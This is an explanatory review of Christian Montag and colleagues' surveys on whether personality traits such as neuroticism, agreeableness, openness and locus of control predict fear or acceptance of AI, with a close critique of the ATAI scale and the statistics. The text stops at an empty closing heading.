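# Christian Montag on personality traits as predictors of attitudes toward AI

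## What did Montag and his colleagues measure?

Christian Montag is a German psychologist who studies how people and digital technology affect each other. He and various co-authors have published a series of surveys on attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI). In several of these surveys, they tested whether stable personality traits, such as a tendency to worry, predict who fears AI and who welcomes it.

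Montag was professor of molecular psychology at Ulm University from 2014 to 2024. He has been Distinguished Professor of Cognitive and Brain Sciences at the University of Macau since April 2025. He studied internet addiction before he began studying AI. Cornelia Sindermann, a colleague at Ulm, was lead author of the first two studies in the series. Many of the Chinese students in the first study came from a university in Chengdu where Montag held a visiting post. Raian Ali, who co-wrote several of the later papers, works at a university in Qatar where Montag also has a post.

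In a magazine article for the University of Macau, Montag points out that even leading AI researchers disagree about where the technology is heading, and argues that public attitudes will help shape how it develops and where people use it. He thinks governments need to know whether their citizens are ready. In *On trust in humans and trust in artificial intelligence*, Montag, Becker and Li (2024) add that attitudes also matter economically, because people have to trust AI before they will use it, and how much they use it affects national economies and jobs. The team also had in mind employers, who might offer training to people likely to fear the AI systems they are about to work with.

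The studies all use nearly the same design. People fill in one questionnaire about themselves and another about AI, and the researchers check whether the two sets of scores correlate.

### The Big Five

For personality the team mostly used the Big Five, the most widely accepted way of describing how people differ. Psychologists arrived at it by looking for patterns in the words people use to describe one another. The five traits are:

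- **Openness**: the tendency to seek out new ideas and experiences.
- **Conscientiousness**: being diligent, orderly and self-disciplined.
- **Extraversion**: being outgoing, sociable and assertive.
- **Agreeableness**: being helpful, considerate and unselfish.
- **Neuroticism**: the tendency to be anxious, to worry and to feel low. The word is not a diagnosis here, and everybody has a score somewhere on the range.

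The questionnaire is the Big Five Inventory, a list of 44 short self-descriptions that people rate from 1 (very inapplicable) to 5 (very applicable). Each trait has eight to ten items. Some are scored in reverse, so a person who prefers routine work scores lower on openness. In the Chinese half of the team's 2022 survey, that item had almost no relation to the other openness items, but the researchers kept it to stay with the original scoring. The flaw is small, but it affects the measure of openness, one of the traits on which the German and Chinese results differed.

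### Five statements about AI

The team measured attitudes toward AI with its own instrument, the ATAI scale, which Sindermann, Sha and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Assessing the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence*. The scale has five statements and comes in German, Chinese and English versions. Respondents rate how much they agree that they fear AI, that they trust it, that it will destroy humankind, that it will benefit humankind, and that it will cause many job losses. The trust and benefit statements together give a score for acceptance of AI, and the other three give a score for fear of AI.

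The scale's content came from a debate then running in the German media about jobs and the fate of humankind. Scale builders usually write a large pool of candidate items and use data to select the best. The team, short of money and working in three languages, did not do this, which they list as a limitation. As a result, the scale leaves out some concerns, such as privacy, although the team names it as a common worry.

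In the 2021 and 2022 studies, people answered on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree). A 2024 study, which looked at a different set of traits, used a scale from 1 to 5. A fear score of 4 is therefore below the midpoint in the earlier studies and well above it in the later one. This means average scores can't be compared directly between the two formats, though correlations remain fairly comparable.

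### How to read the numbers

Almost every result in this research is a correlation, written r, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two scores move together. Its square is the share of variance the two scores have in common, or how much of the difference between people on one score goes along with differences on the other. Squaring makes small correlations much smaller. When Montag and colleagues compared trust in other humans with trust in AI, the two shared about 4 percent of their variance in Germany and 11 percent in Singapore, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.2 and 0.33. With a correlation of 0.2 and bell-shaped scores, a person in the upper half on one measure has about a 56 percent chance of being in the upper half on the other, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

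In the German samples, women accepted AI less than men did on average, and women also tend to score higher on neuroticism. A correlation between neuroticism and low acceptance might therefore only reflect the gender difference. A regression estimates how each predictor relates to the outcome while holding the others constant, so here it would in effect compare more and less neurotic people of the same gender. It cannot show that the trait causes the attitude.

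Cronbach's alpha, usually between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the items of a scale measure the same thing. By a common rule of thumb, 0.7 is adequate. Alpha rises with both the number of items and how strongly they correlate. Its standardised form equals kr / (1 + (k - 1)r), where k is the number of items and r is their average correlation with each other. Two items that correlate at 0.48 give an alpha of 0.65, while ten items that correlate at the same level give 0.90. A scale as short as the ATAI therefore has a lower alpha than a longer scale with the same average correlation.

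### The 2021 validation

Sindermann and colleagues gave the ATAI to 461 people in Germany, 413 in China and 84 native English speakers in London. Most were students in their early twenties. Women made up three quarters of the German sample and about a third of the Chinese one.

Montag and his colleagues first checked whether the five statements yield two scores. Factor analysis, a method for finding which items people answer alike, produced the same two groups in all three countries, one covering trust and benefit and the other covering fear, destruction and job losses. This two-part structure fitted the answers much better in some countries than in others. On one standard index of misfit, where values below 0.08 count as good, the German data scored 0.075, the British 0.127 and the Chinese 0.202.

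The statement about job losses fit the fear scale poorly. Its loading, which shows how strongly an item reflects the factor behind it, was only 0.42 in Germany, 0.29 in Britain and 0.23 in China, whereas the plain statement about fearing AI loaded above 0.8 in all three countries. Montag and his colleagues suggest that students at a technology-oriented Chinese university expect to work with AI and do not feel threatened by it, and that the item might do better among employed people whose jobs are at risk. A simpler possible explanation is that people can predict that AI will cost many jobs without being afraid of it. The team kept the item, so the fear score has always partly reflected such predictions.

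Alpha for the two scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.73 across the three countries, and in the 2022 survey it was 0.55 for fear in the Chinese sample. Unreliable scores make correlations look smaller than they are. The five items can produce more reliable scores, though. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), by a different team, reports 0.85 for acceptance (on a closely related index meant for two-item scales) and an alpha of 0.77 for fear.

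Montag and his colleagues also checked whether the scores were related to behaviour. They showed the German and Chinese participants pictures and short descriptions of five products and asked how willing they were to use each: self-driving cars, the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, a social robot called Pepper and a humanlike robot called Erica. People with higher acceptance were more willing to use every product, with correlations between 0.31 (Siri) and 0.47 (self-driving cars) in Germany and similar ones in China. People with higher fear were less willing, but the correlations were weak, between -0.10 and -0.25. Most of the evidence that the ATAI is related to what people want to use therefore comes from the acceptance score.

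Participants read an introduction to AI in daily life and answered these product questions before the ATAI, and both could have influenced their ATAI answers. To check, Sindermann and colleagues ran a control survey of 82 people in China without the introduction and without saying that the products involved AI. Average acceptance was almost identical (6.93, against 6.88 in the main Chinese sample). The correlation between acceptance and willingness to use a self-driving car was still clear, at 0.52. For Siri it dropped to 0.20, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a group that size.

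All of this is stated willingness. About 3 percent of the Germans and 4 percent of the Chinese reported ever having used a self-driving car. For Siri, the figures were 26 and 65 percent.

The Chinese sample scored about two points higher on acceptance than the German one. The authors advise caution about this difference because their tests supported equal loadings across countries but not equal baselines, so a German and a Chinese respondent with the same underlying attitude might choose different numbers. Correlations within each country do not depend on equal baselines.

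### Longer and shorter questionnaires

A longer questionnaire can help show whether five statements are too few. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS), by the psychologists Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway, has twelve positive and eight negative statements. According to *Tool, Threat, Tutor, Talk, and Trend*, the positive ones present AI as a useful tool, the way of the future and a source of economic opportunity. The negative ones express worry, mistrust, loss of control and a sense that AI is evil.

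Montag and Ali (2025), in *Can We Assess Attitudes Toward AI with Single Items*, gave two German-speaking samples of 151 and 386 people both questionnaires and two single questions, one on positive and one on negative attitudes. Only 157 people in the second sample knew ChatGPT, and Montag and Ali calculated the correlations separately for those who knew it and those who did not.

| Pair of scores | Knew ChatGPT (157 people) | Did not know it (229 people) |
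|---|---|---|
| ATAI acceptance and GAAIS positive | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| ATAI fear and GAAIS negative | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Positive single item and ATAI acceptance | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Negative single item and ATAI fear | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Negative single item and ATAI acceptance | -0.70 | -0.71 |
| ATAI acceptance and ATAI fear | -0.57 | -0.62 |

Correlations of 0.73 to 0.79 with a twenty-item questionnaire are high for scales this short, so the ATAI seems to capture most of what the GAAIS does. Montag and Ali also found that every measure was linked to trust in ChatGPT. In the first sample, they then ran a stepwise regression, which adds predictors one at a time by how much each improves the prediction, and ATAI acceptance was the best predictor of trust. In the second sample, more than one measure contributed to the prediction.

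The single items also did well, but among people who knew ChatGPT, the negative item correlated slightly more strongly with low acceptance than with fear. It seems to measure general disapproval, which is a problem for anyone who wants to study fear in particular.

### Why acceptance and fear get separate scores

The ATTARI-12, a questionnaire introduced in *Attitudes towards AI*, places each person on a single scale from aversion to enthusiasm instead of measuring acceptance and fear separately. This is simpler, and the table gives it some support, since acceptance and fear clearly run in opposite directions.

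But the two scores share only about a third of their variance, or a little more, so people can score high or low on both. In his article for the University of Macau, Montag reports that participants in a Chinese sample who had positive attitudes did not necessarily report fewer negative ones, and that some were both enthusiastic and anxious about AI. A single scale from negative to positive would place such a person in the middle, alongside someone with no feelings about AI. Schepman and Rodway (2026), in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, likewise treat this ambivalence as something a general scale should capture. Separate scores matter for personality research because a trait may be associated with one score and not the other, as neuroticism was with fear in the German part of the 2022 survey.

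### What people think of when they read "AI"

A more basic objection to the ATAI, the GAAIS and the ATTARI-12 is that none of them is about a particular system. One respondent may picture the Terminator and another a voice assistant. This matters because opinions depend on how AI is used. *Tool, Threat, Tutor, Talk, and Trend* reports that participants in the work behind the GAAIS liked AI in astronomy, law and pharmacology but disliked it in healthcare and psychological counselling. The team did not ask participants in the 2022 survey which products they had in mind, and conceded that this might have blurred the results.

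Montag accepts that the concept is broad but argues that the general attitude is still informative. In the Chinese study, people with more favourable general attitudes to AI also reported more trust in or use of ChatGPT and Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. He concludes that general attitudes can help predict who will adopt AI in different areas of life.

This helps somewhat, because people's answers are evidently not random, whatever they have in mind. But AlShakhsi, Yankouskaya and colleagues, including Montag, describe the links in that same study as far from perfect in *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale*. The team itself noticed another problem in 2021. One of the two acceptance statements is about trusting AI, so a correlation with trust in a particular product may come partly from the repeated word "trust".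 Sindermann and colleagues therefore left the product-trust ratings out of their validation and reported only willingness to use. The same doubt applies to the later findings on trust in chatbots, but less to the findings on use.

Researchers can also address the objection by naming the technology. AlShakhsi and colleagues reworded the five statements to refer to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and gave them to 576 Chinese users together with the original ATAI. One version asked about such models in general and another about the model each person used most. Acceptance of AI strongly predicted acceptance of language models, and fear of AI predicted fear of them. These users, at least, answered similarly whether the statements referred to AI or to language models.

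## Which of the Big Five traits went with fear or acceptance of AI?

Sindermann, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptance and Fear of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the Big Five scores of 367 people in Germany and 879 in China with their scores on the ATAI scale. More neurotic people feared AI slightly more in both countries. In China, people high in openness or agreeableness accepted AI more, while in Germany none of the five traits went with acceptance. As far as the researchers knew, no earlier study had tested all five traits against general attitudes toward AI.

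### Who took part

In Germany, the team used social media, television and other channels to advertise an online survey about technology use. Anyone who understood German could take part, and participants received feedback on their personality scores in return. They were 18 to 77 years old, with an average age of 35. About half had a university degree, and 63 percent were women.

The Chinese participants were much more alike. Their average age was 21, three quarters were women, and 819 of the 879 were undergraduates. The team recruited students in psychology courses at Tianjin Normal University, and these students invited friends from on and off campus. Each participant received 8 to 12 yuan, less than two US dollars.

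Both totals exclude people whose answers were unusable. Of 431 Germans, the team dropped 35 who gave an age under 18 or over 100, 28 who failed a simple ranking task and one who chose the same answer throughout a page. Of 1,109 Chinese participants, it dropped 91 for missing answers, 61 for unusual completion times, 41 for repeating one answer throughout a page, 29 for implausible birth dates and 8 for their stated age. Different kinds of careless respondents may remain in the two samples, because the Chinese software made it impossible to fail the ranking task and the German survey did not record completion times.

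Average acceptance was 6.50 out of 10 in China and 4.26 in Germany, a gap similar to that in the 2021 validation. Average fear was 4.09 in both countries, whereas in 2021 the German participants were more fearful than the Chinese participants. Sindermann and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the German sample in the later survey was more varied.

### One prediction

The team made only one prediction, that more neurotic people in both countries would accept AI less and fear it more. Anxiety is a component of neuroticism in the Big Five Inventory, so it seemed reasonable that neurotic people would worry about a new technology.

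Earlier research gave mixed support to the idea that neurotic people view AI more negatively. According to Sindermann and colleagues, one study had found more negative attitudes toward robots among neurotic people, and in another, neurotic people agreed less, on some measures, with automated advice about threats. But a study of trust in AI had found almost no correlation with neuroticism. Agreeable people had reported more trust in digital assistants in one study and in automation in another, but the findings overall were too inconsistent for the team to make predictions about the four traits other than neuroticism, so they treated those traits as exploratory.

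### The correlations

The table shows each trait's correlation with acceptance and fear of AI. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation, using the usual threshold of a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this far from zero if the true correlation were zero.

| Trait | Acceptance, Germany | Acceptance, China | Fear, Germany | Fear, China |
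|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | -0.06 | 0.19* | -0.03 | -0.02 |
| Conscientiousness | -0.03 | 0.12* | -0.08 | -0.09* |
| Extraversion | -0.06 | 0.09* | -0.03 | -0.10* |
| Agreeableness | -0.07 | 0.17* | -0.06 | -0.15* |
| Neuroticism | -0.04 | -0.09* | 0.14* | 0.14* |

The prediction about fear held in both countries. The prediction about acceptance held weakly in China but not in Germany, where the correlation was -0.04.

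Nine of the ten Chinese correlations are significant, but only one of the German ones is. Part of this gap comes from sample size. A correlation has to reach about 0.07 to be significant in the Chinese sample of 879 people and about 0.10 in the German sample of 367, so the Chinese correlation of 0.09 between extraversion and acceptance would not have been significant in the German sample. But sample size cannot explain the whole gap, because four of the five correlations with acceptance were positive in China and slightly negative in Germany.

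### How firm is the link between neuroticism and fear?

The German correlation between neuroticism and fear has a p-value of 0.006, but this is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test, because the team ran ten tests in each country. If no trait were linked to attitudes toward AI, ten independent tests would still produce at least one result below the usual 0.05 threshold about 40 percent of the time.

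Sindermann and colleagues therefore also applied the Holm correction, which tests the p-values in order, starting with the smallest. The smallest must be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, which is 0.005 for ten tests. If it is, the next must be below 0.05 divided by nine, and so on until one fails. The smallest German p-value, 0.006, is just above the first threshold, so no German correlation remains significant after the correction. In China all nine remain significant.

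This weakens the finding less than it seems to, because the correction treats all ten tests as exploratory, and the team had predicted this link. If we count only the two tests that the prediction covered, the threshold for the smaller p-value is 0.025, and the German result is well below it. The Chinese sample provides an independent test, with a p-value below 0.001. Across all 1,246 people, chance alone would produce a correlation as large as 0.14 less than once in 100,000 such surveys, so the number of tests is unlikely to explain the link.

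The size of the link is less certain than its existence. Both samples gave a correlation of exactly 0.14, but that match is partly luck. By the standard calculation, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.24 for the German sample and from about 0.07 to 0.20 for the Chinese sample.

### Holding the other traits constant

The team then ran four regressions, one for each attitude in each country. Every model included age and gender, plus only the traits that had correlated significantly with that attitude in that country. A dash in the table means the trait was not in the model.

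| Predictor | Acceptance, Germany | Acceptance, China | Fear, Germany | Fear, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | -0.07 | 0.13* | 0.02 | -0.01 |
| Gender (women compared with men) | -0.32* | -0.04 | 0.06 | -0.07 |
| Openness | – | 0.14* | – | – |
| Conscientiousness | – | -0.02 | – | 0.00 |
| Extraversion | – | -0.01 | – | -0.05 |
| Agreeableness | – | 0.11* | – | -0.11* |
| Neuroticism | – | 0.00 | 0.14* | 0.08 |

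The numbers are in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. A German who scores one standard deviation higher on neuroticism than another of the same age and gender averages 0.14 standard deviations higher on fear of AI, or about 0.3 points on the 0-to-10 scale.

In Germany, the link between neuroticism and fear of AI was just as large after controlling for gender. Women there scored higher on neuroticism than men but feared AI about as much, so gender could not have produced the link. Gender was the only significant predictor of acceptance in Germany.

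In China, the link between neuroticism and fear falls from 0.14 to 0.08, just short of significance (p = 0.059). Big Five scores overlap somewhat, so some of the extra fear among neurotic Chinese participants seems to go along with their also being less agreeable, extraverted or conscientious. Agreeableness keeps most of its link with fear. Conscientiousness loses its links with both attitudes, and extraversion loses its link with acceptance, which suggests that these links came mainly from overlap with other predictors. Extraversion keeps about half of its link with fear, but the remainder is not significant.

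Sindermann and colleagues still conclude that neuroticism is linked to fear in both samples, since the Chinese result was close to significant and in the direction they had predicted. This is reasonable, because testing only for the predicted direction would have given a p-value of about 0.03. But the simple correlations support the conclusion better than the nearly significant regression result does. The regression addresses a narrower question, whether neuroticism helps predict fear once we know a person's other traits, and for China the answer remains unclear.

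The German 0.14 and the Chinese 0.08 also don't show that neuroticism matters more in Germany, because the Chinese model included agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness as well, while neuroticism was the only trait in the German model. Adding the other three traits might have lowered the German figure too. The team posted the data on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, so other researchers can fit the same model in both countries.

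### The overlooked result for agreeableness

In the 2022 survey, neuroticism was the only Big Five trait with a significant link to fear of AI in both Germany and China. In a 2024 follow-up paper, Montag and his co-authors described it as the only trait that the survey had linked to negative attitudes toward AI, but that is true only of the German sample. In China, three other traits also correlated with fear. The correlation for agreeableness (-0.15) was marginally stronger than the one for neuroticism, and agreeableness was the only trait that significantly predicted fear in the Chinese regression.

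The omission matters because the 2024 paper started from neuroticism and examined which part of it was responsible. The Chinese data gave at least as much reason to study agreeableness further. Agreeableness was associated with both more acceptance and less fear in those data, even after controlling for the other traits. This fits earlier findings that agreeable people trust automation and digital assistants more. Since the acceptance score partly measures trust, its link with agreeableness may reflect a general readiness to trust.

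### Do Germany and China really differ?

Agreeableness had a statistically significant correlation with less fear of AI in China but not in Germany. This doesn't show that the correlation differs between the two countries, which would require testing the difference itself. In *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman warns that researchers often find an effect in one analysis, fail to find it in another, and treat this as evidence that the two effects differ.

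Two identical experiments can easily produce p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 by chance, as Gelman shows in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), though nearly everybody would dismiss the first result and take the second as strong evidence. The first result lies 1.3 standard errors from zero and the second 2.8, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Because each result has its own chance error, the gap of about 1.5 standard errors is only about one standard error of the difference.

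Sindermann and colleagues tested whether the correlations differed between Germany and China, and for fear, none of the five differed significantly. The German correlation between agreeableness and fear was -0.06, but with 367 people the true value could plausibly lie between about -0.16 and 0.04, a range that includes the Chinese figure of -0.15. The German sample was too small to show whether agreeable Germans fear AI less.

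The correlations with acceptance, by contrast, differed significantly between China and Germany for every trait except neuroticism. The differences for conscientiousness and extraversion would not remain significant after a Holm correction across all ten comparisons, but those for openness and agreeableness easily would. The clearest difference was for openness, which correlated with acceptance at 0.19 in China and -0.06 in Germany.

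### Why openness might matter only in China

The authors do not specifically explain this contrast. They suggest that the Chinese government's public support for AI may have raised acceptance in general, but a general rise would not by itself explain why open people differ from everyone else.

Some technical explanations for the difference between the two countries look unlikely. German openness scores varied slightly more than Chinese ones, and acceptance varied about as much in both countries, so a narrow range of scores is unlikely to have weakened the German correlation. The scales were also about equally consistent, with alphas for openness of 0.78 in Germany and 0.75 in China, and for acceptance of 0.60 and 0.65. The item about routine work fitted the Chinese openness scale badly, but that would normally add noise and make the Chinese correlation smaller.

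A more serious problem is that the two samples differ in much more than nationality. One consists mostly of students in and around one Chinese university, the other of German adults of all ages who chose to answer a survey about technology. Openness might go with acceptance among students everywhere, or among psychology students in particular. Sindermann and colleagues controlled for age within each country, but this does not remove the other differences between students and the wider adult population. Acceptance also rose with age in the Chinese sample, with a correlation of 0.17, almost as strong as the one for openness. The age range in that sample was narrow, so the correlation may reflect other differences between the few older participants and the undergraduates more than age itself.

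The way people fill in questionnaires could also partly explain these correlations. In China, the four traits that most people would consider desirable all went with more acceptance, and neuroticism went with less. Some participants may simply have described both themselves and AI favourably, which would produce small correlations like these across all five traits. Sindermann and colleagues report no measure of this tendency. It cannot easily explain everything, since open people in China did not report less fear than others, and openness still predicted acceptance with the other four traits held constant.

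Openness was correlated only with acceptance of AI. Its correlation with fear was close to zero in both countries, so the more open Chinese participants were on average more favourable to AI but no less afraid of it.

### Germany and Singapore

Montag, Schulz and colleagues (2026) return to the question in Germany and Singapore in *Revisiting associations between personality and attitudes towards AI by considering different AI-attitude-frameworks*. The 2022 survey measured attitudes only with the five ATAI statements, so it could not show whether a trait was linked to attitudes toward AI more generally or just to those statements. The 2026 paper, as its title indicates, considers more than one framework, which can help show whether the choice of questionnaire affects which traits seem to matter.

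## What lies behind the link with neuroticism, and which other traits matter?

The Big Five Inventory gives a single score for neuroticism, so someone who is easily frightened and someone who often feels low may both score high. Montag, Ali and Davis (2024), in *Affective neuroscience theory and attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, therefore used a questionnaire that scores fear, sadness and anger separately. All three were positively associated with fear of AI, and sadness was the best predictor.

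### Panksepp's emotional systems

The questionnaire is based on the work of Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in animals. He used electrical stimulation, brain lesions and drugs to identify seven emotional systems that humans share with other mammals. He wrote their names in capitals to show that he meant brain systems and not everyday feelings. The positive systems are SEEKING, CARE, PLAY and LUST. The negative ones are FEAR, which helps an animal escape danger; ANGER, which responds to frustration and fights over territory; and SADNESS, which responds to separation, as when a young animal loses its mother.

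In Panksepp's theory, people differ in personality partly because these systems differ between brains. In 2021, Montag, Davis and two colleagues pooled earlier studies and found that people with high FEAR, SADNESS and ANGER scores tend to be more neurotic. They concluded that these three systems, which lie deep in the brain, drive neuroticism.

The pooled correlations can't establish that direction. Two questionnaires that both ask about feeling anxious or low will correlate regardless of what happens in the brain. But the scales are useful here even if the theory is wrong, because they separate tendencies that a neuroticism score combines.

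### Sadness was the best predictor

The Affective Neuroscience Personality Scales (ANPS), which Davis developed with Panksepp, have 14 statements for each system except LUST, which they omit because people may not answer questions about sex honestly. They also include a scale for spirituality, which matters in the treatment of addiction.

Montag, Ali and Davis recruited 402 volunteers through a website about the ANPS and gave them feedback on their scores in return. They excluded people who were under 18, whose English was too weak or who gave the same answer throughout, which left 351. The average age was 35, and about three quarters had at least a bachelor's degree. They did not record where people lived, so they could not look for the kind of differences between countries found in the 2022 survey.

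SADNESS alone explained 3.7 percent of the variance in fear of AI, a correlation of 0.19. The researchers' stepwise regression then added spirituality, which raised the explained variance to 5.5 percent, and left out FEAR and ANGER. The emotional systems were at most weakly related to acceptance of AI.

The link with SADNESS is unlikely to result from running many tests. The researchers correlated seven scales with two attitudes, so a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.004. The regression result implies a p-value of about 0.0003.

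SADNESS's lead over FEAR is less secure. People who score high on one tend to score high on the other, and when two predictors overlap, a stepwise regression can keep one and drop the other because of a small chance difference. If FEAR and SADNESS scores correlated at 0.6, for example, a gap of less than about 0.09 between their correlations with fear of AI would not be statistically significant in a sample of this size. In SADNESS's favour, it came out ahead even though its scale had the lower Cronbach's alpha (0.83, against 0.92 for FEAR), which would normally weaken its correlations.

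It is also unclear whether sadness predicts fear of AI better than neuroticism as a whole. The correlation of 0.19 for sadness is higher than the 0.14 for neuroticism in the 2022 survey, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.29, which includes 0.14. The volunteers did not fill in a Big Five questionnaire, so the researchers could not compare sadness and neuroticism in the same people.

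### Why would sad people fear AI?

SADNESS correlated with all three statements in the fear score, most strongly with the statement that AI will destroy humankind. Montag, Ali and Davis explain this through separation distress. Being alone is dangerous for humans, especially children, and the pain of losing someone drives people to seek support from others. They suggest that a stable relationship might protect against negative attitudes toward AI, and that people might view AI more favourably if it met their social needs.

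One questionnaire is limited evidence for this explanation, and the researchers did not ask whether people were in a relationship or felt lonely. A simpler explanation is that people who often feel low expect bad outcomes in general, including from AI. That would fit the strong link with the most pessimistic of the three statements at least as well. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by testing whether loneliness predicts fear of AI among people who are equally pessimistic about other things, such as the economy or their own health.

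Montag, Ali and Davis also based the SADNESS scores on people's descriptions of themselves and measured nothing in the brain. They list the use of self-reports among the study's limitations and note that a survey done at one point in time cannot separate cause from effect. Someone convinced that AI will wipe out humanity might well feel sadder as a result, although this seems unlikely to explain most of a link with a fairly stable trait.

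More spiritual people, who report being moved by the beauty of creation or drawing inner peace from their spirituality, feared AI more and accepted it less. The researchers had not predicted this, and they say it would not remain significant after correcting for the number of correlations they tested. The stepwise regression does not resolve this problem, because they included spirituality as a candidate after seeing that it correlated with fear of AI, so the link still needs testing in another study.

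### Feeling in control

Locus of control describes whether people believe that they control their own lives (internal) or that outside forces do (external), and it is a matter of degree. Someone who feels in control might expect to cope with whatever changes AI brings. In *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence and locus of control*, Montag, Schulz and colleagues (2025) surveyed 543 people from several countries and found that those with a more internal locus of control had more positive attitudes toward AI.

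They wanted to know why, and proposed a new trait, AI pessimism aversion. They define it as an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its potential dangers. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman had written about pessimism aversion in 2023. *The pessimism aversion trap is our tendency to look away and ignore*, a set of reading notes, quotes passages in which he describes it as a gut refusal to accept that something deeply destabilising could happen, most common among people in secure and powerful positions.

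Montag, Schulz and colleagues then fitted a mediation model, which splits the link between two scores into a part that runs through a third score and a part that does not. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Estimate how strongly internal locus of control goes with pessimism aversion.
2. Estimate how strongly pessimism aversion goes with positive attitudes among people with the same locus of control.
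3. Multiply the two estimates. The product is the indirect link, the part that runs through pessimism aversion.
4. Subtract it from the total link between locus of control and positive attitudes. The remainder is the direct link.

They found that pessimism aversion accounted for part of the link. They interpret this to mean that people who feel in control of their lives tend to play down the dangers of AI, which makes them more favourable to it.

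However, pessimism aversion overlapped strongly with the attitudes it was supposed to explain. The researchers measured those attitudes with one positive and one negative item, like those Montag and Ali had tested. Someone who sees great benefits in AI and neglects its dangers will naturally score high on the positive item and low on the negative one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that internal locus of control correlates at 0.20 with both pessimism aversion and positive attitudes, and that those two correlate at 0.70. Step 1 gives 0.20, step 2 gives 0.69, and their product is 0.14, which leaves a direct link of 0.06. In the model, pessimism aversion would account for more than two thirds of the link, even if it were just a second measurement of the same attitude.

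The definition is also a problem because calling a view "overly" optimistic assumes that we know how optimistic people should be about AI, and experts disagree about that. A person who has studied the dangers and thinks they are small could answer the questions in the same way as someone who refuses to think about them. To tell the two apart, researchers could show people evidence of a danger and see who ignores it. Without such a test, I see little reason to treat pessimism aversion as anything more than a favourable attitude toward AI.

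Montag, Schulz and colleagues also expected people who dislike risk to score lower on pessimism aversion, since the future of AI is so uncertain, but they found that the two were more or less unrelated. This may be because people who dislike risk avoid only what they consider risky, so a cautious person who thinks AI is safe would have no reason to avoid it.

### Conspiracy beliefs, explanations and confidence

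Montag and his colleagues sort the influences on attitudes toward AI using their IMPACT framework, which stands for the interplay of modality, person, area, country or culture, and transparency. Personality traits belong under "person". *Attitude Towards AI* (Babiker, Alshakhsi and colleagues, 2025), which Montag co-wrote, examined several parts of the framework together in 281 people from the UK and 281 from the Arab world.

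People with a more internal locus of control accepted AI more, while those with a more external one feared it more.

Babiker and colleagues found that people who believed in conspiracy theories also feared AI more. *Attitudes towards AI*, the paper that introduced the ATTARI-12, similarly linked conspiracy thinking to negative attitudes. Babiker and colleagues had reasoned that such people might expect some evil force to use AI to destroy humankind. The fear score includes a similar statement, which may account for part of the link with fear.

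The researchers also asked about explainable AI, meaning systems that give understandable reasons for what they do. People who thought such explanations were important, or already available, accepted AI more, and those who thought explanations were hard to get feared it more. Companies can improve these explanations much more easily than anyone can change a personality trait. But people who already like AI may be more inclined to believe that explanations exist.

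Two other papers Montag co-authored seem to use the same 562 respondents, so their findings are not independent confirmation. One of them, *Artificial Intelligence vs. Users' Well-Being and the Role of Personal Factors* (Liebherr, Babiker and colleagues, 2025), examined how much respondents thought AI contributed to people's well-being. With the Big Five, age, gender and self-rated AI skill held constant, those with a more internal locus of control thought AI contributed more, with standardised coefficients of 0.11 in the UK and 0.28 in the Arab sample. For external locus of control, both coefficients were close to zero.

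The other paper is about self-efficacy, or confidence in one's own ability to cope. Naiseh, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards AI: The Interplay of Self-Efficacy, Well-Being, and Competency*, measured it with a single question about handling the challenges of everyday life. Self-efficacy correlated with positive attitudes toward AI at 0.21 in the UK sample and 0.22 in the Arab sample, and with negative attitudes at -0.21 and -0.20.

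Self-efficacy correlated about twice as strongly with AI's perceived contribution to well-being, at 0.44 and 0.51. I would not read much into the higher figures. The team measured that contribution with a standard well-being questionnaire, changing only the introduction to ask people to think of AI while rating how often they had various feelings. A generally happy, confident person may give high ratings regardless of the introduction. The same problem affects the coefficients for locus of control in the study by Liebherr and colleagues.

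Naiseh and colleagues also tested whether self-rated skill in using AI mediates the link between self-efficacy and positive attitudes. In the UK, the total link was 0.195, made up of 0.089 through skill and a direct link of 0.106. In the Arab sample, the total was 0.217, with 0.079 through skill and a direct link of 0.138. The researchers describe the mediation as full in the UK and partial in the Arab sample, because the direct link was significant only in the latter. But the two direct links are nearly the same size, and each accounts for more than half of the total. Confident people may also simply rate themselves as more skilled at everything, including AI.

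### Trust in technology and trust in people

Confidence with technology, or technology self-efficacy, is a closer match to attitudes toward AI than general confidence is. In 2023, Montag, Kraus, Baumann and Rozgonjuk found that its links with both acceptance and fear of AI were mediated by the propensity to trust automated technology, which is a person's general readiness to rely on such systems. People who felt able to handle technology tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more viewed AI more favourably. This is plausible, but trusting automated technology and accepting AI overlap as measures, since the acceptance score itself partly measures trust.

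In a study of 90 young Chinese men, Montag and his colleagues tested whether trust in other people is related to trust in AI. Dolan (2023), in *Neuroimaging study finds trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are unrelated*, reports that men who trusted other people more did not trust AI more. Brain scans showed a link between brain structure and trust in people, but no significant link between brain structure and trust in AI.

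The questions on trusting people came from an agreeableness scale, so the result is some evidence against the idea that agreeable people in China accept AI because they are generally trusting. But a study of 90 people would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about half the time, and Montag called the findings preliminary. He and two colleagues later studied the same question in Germany, where they found a small positive link, and in Singapore, where they found a moderate one.

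## How much does personality explain, and do other researchers find the same?

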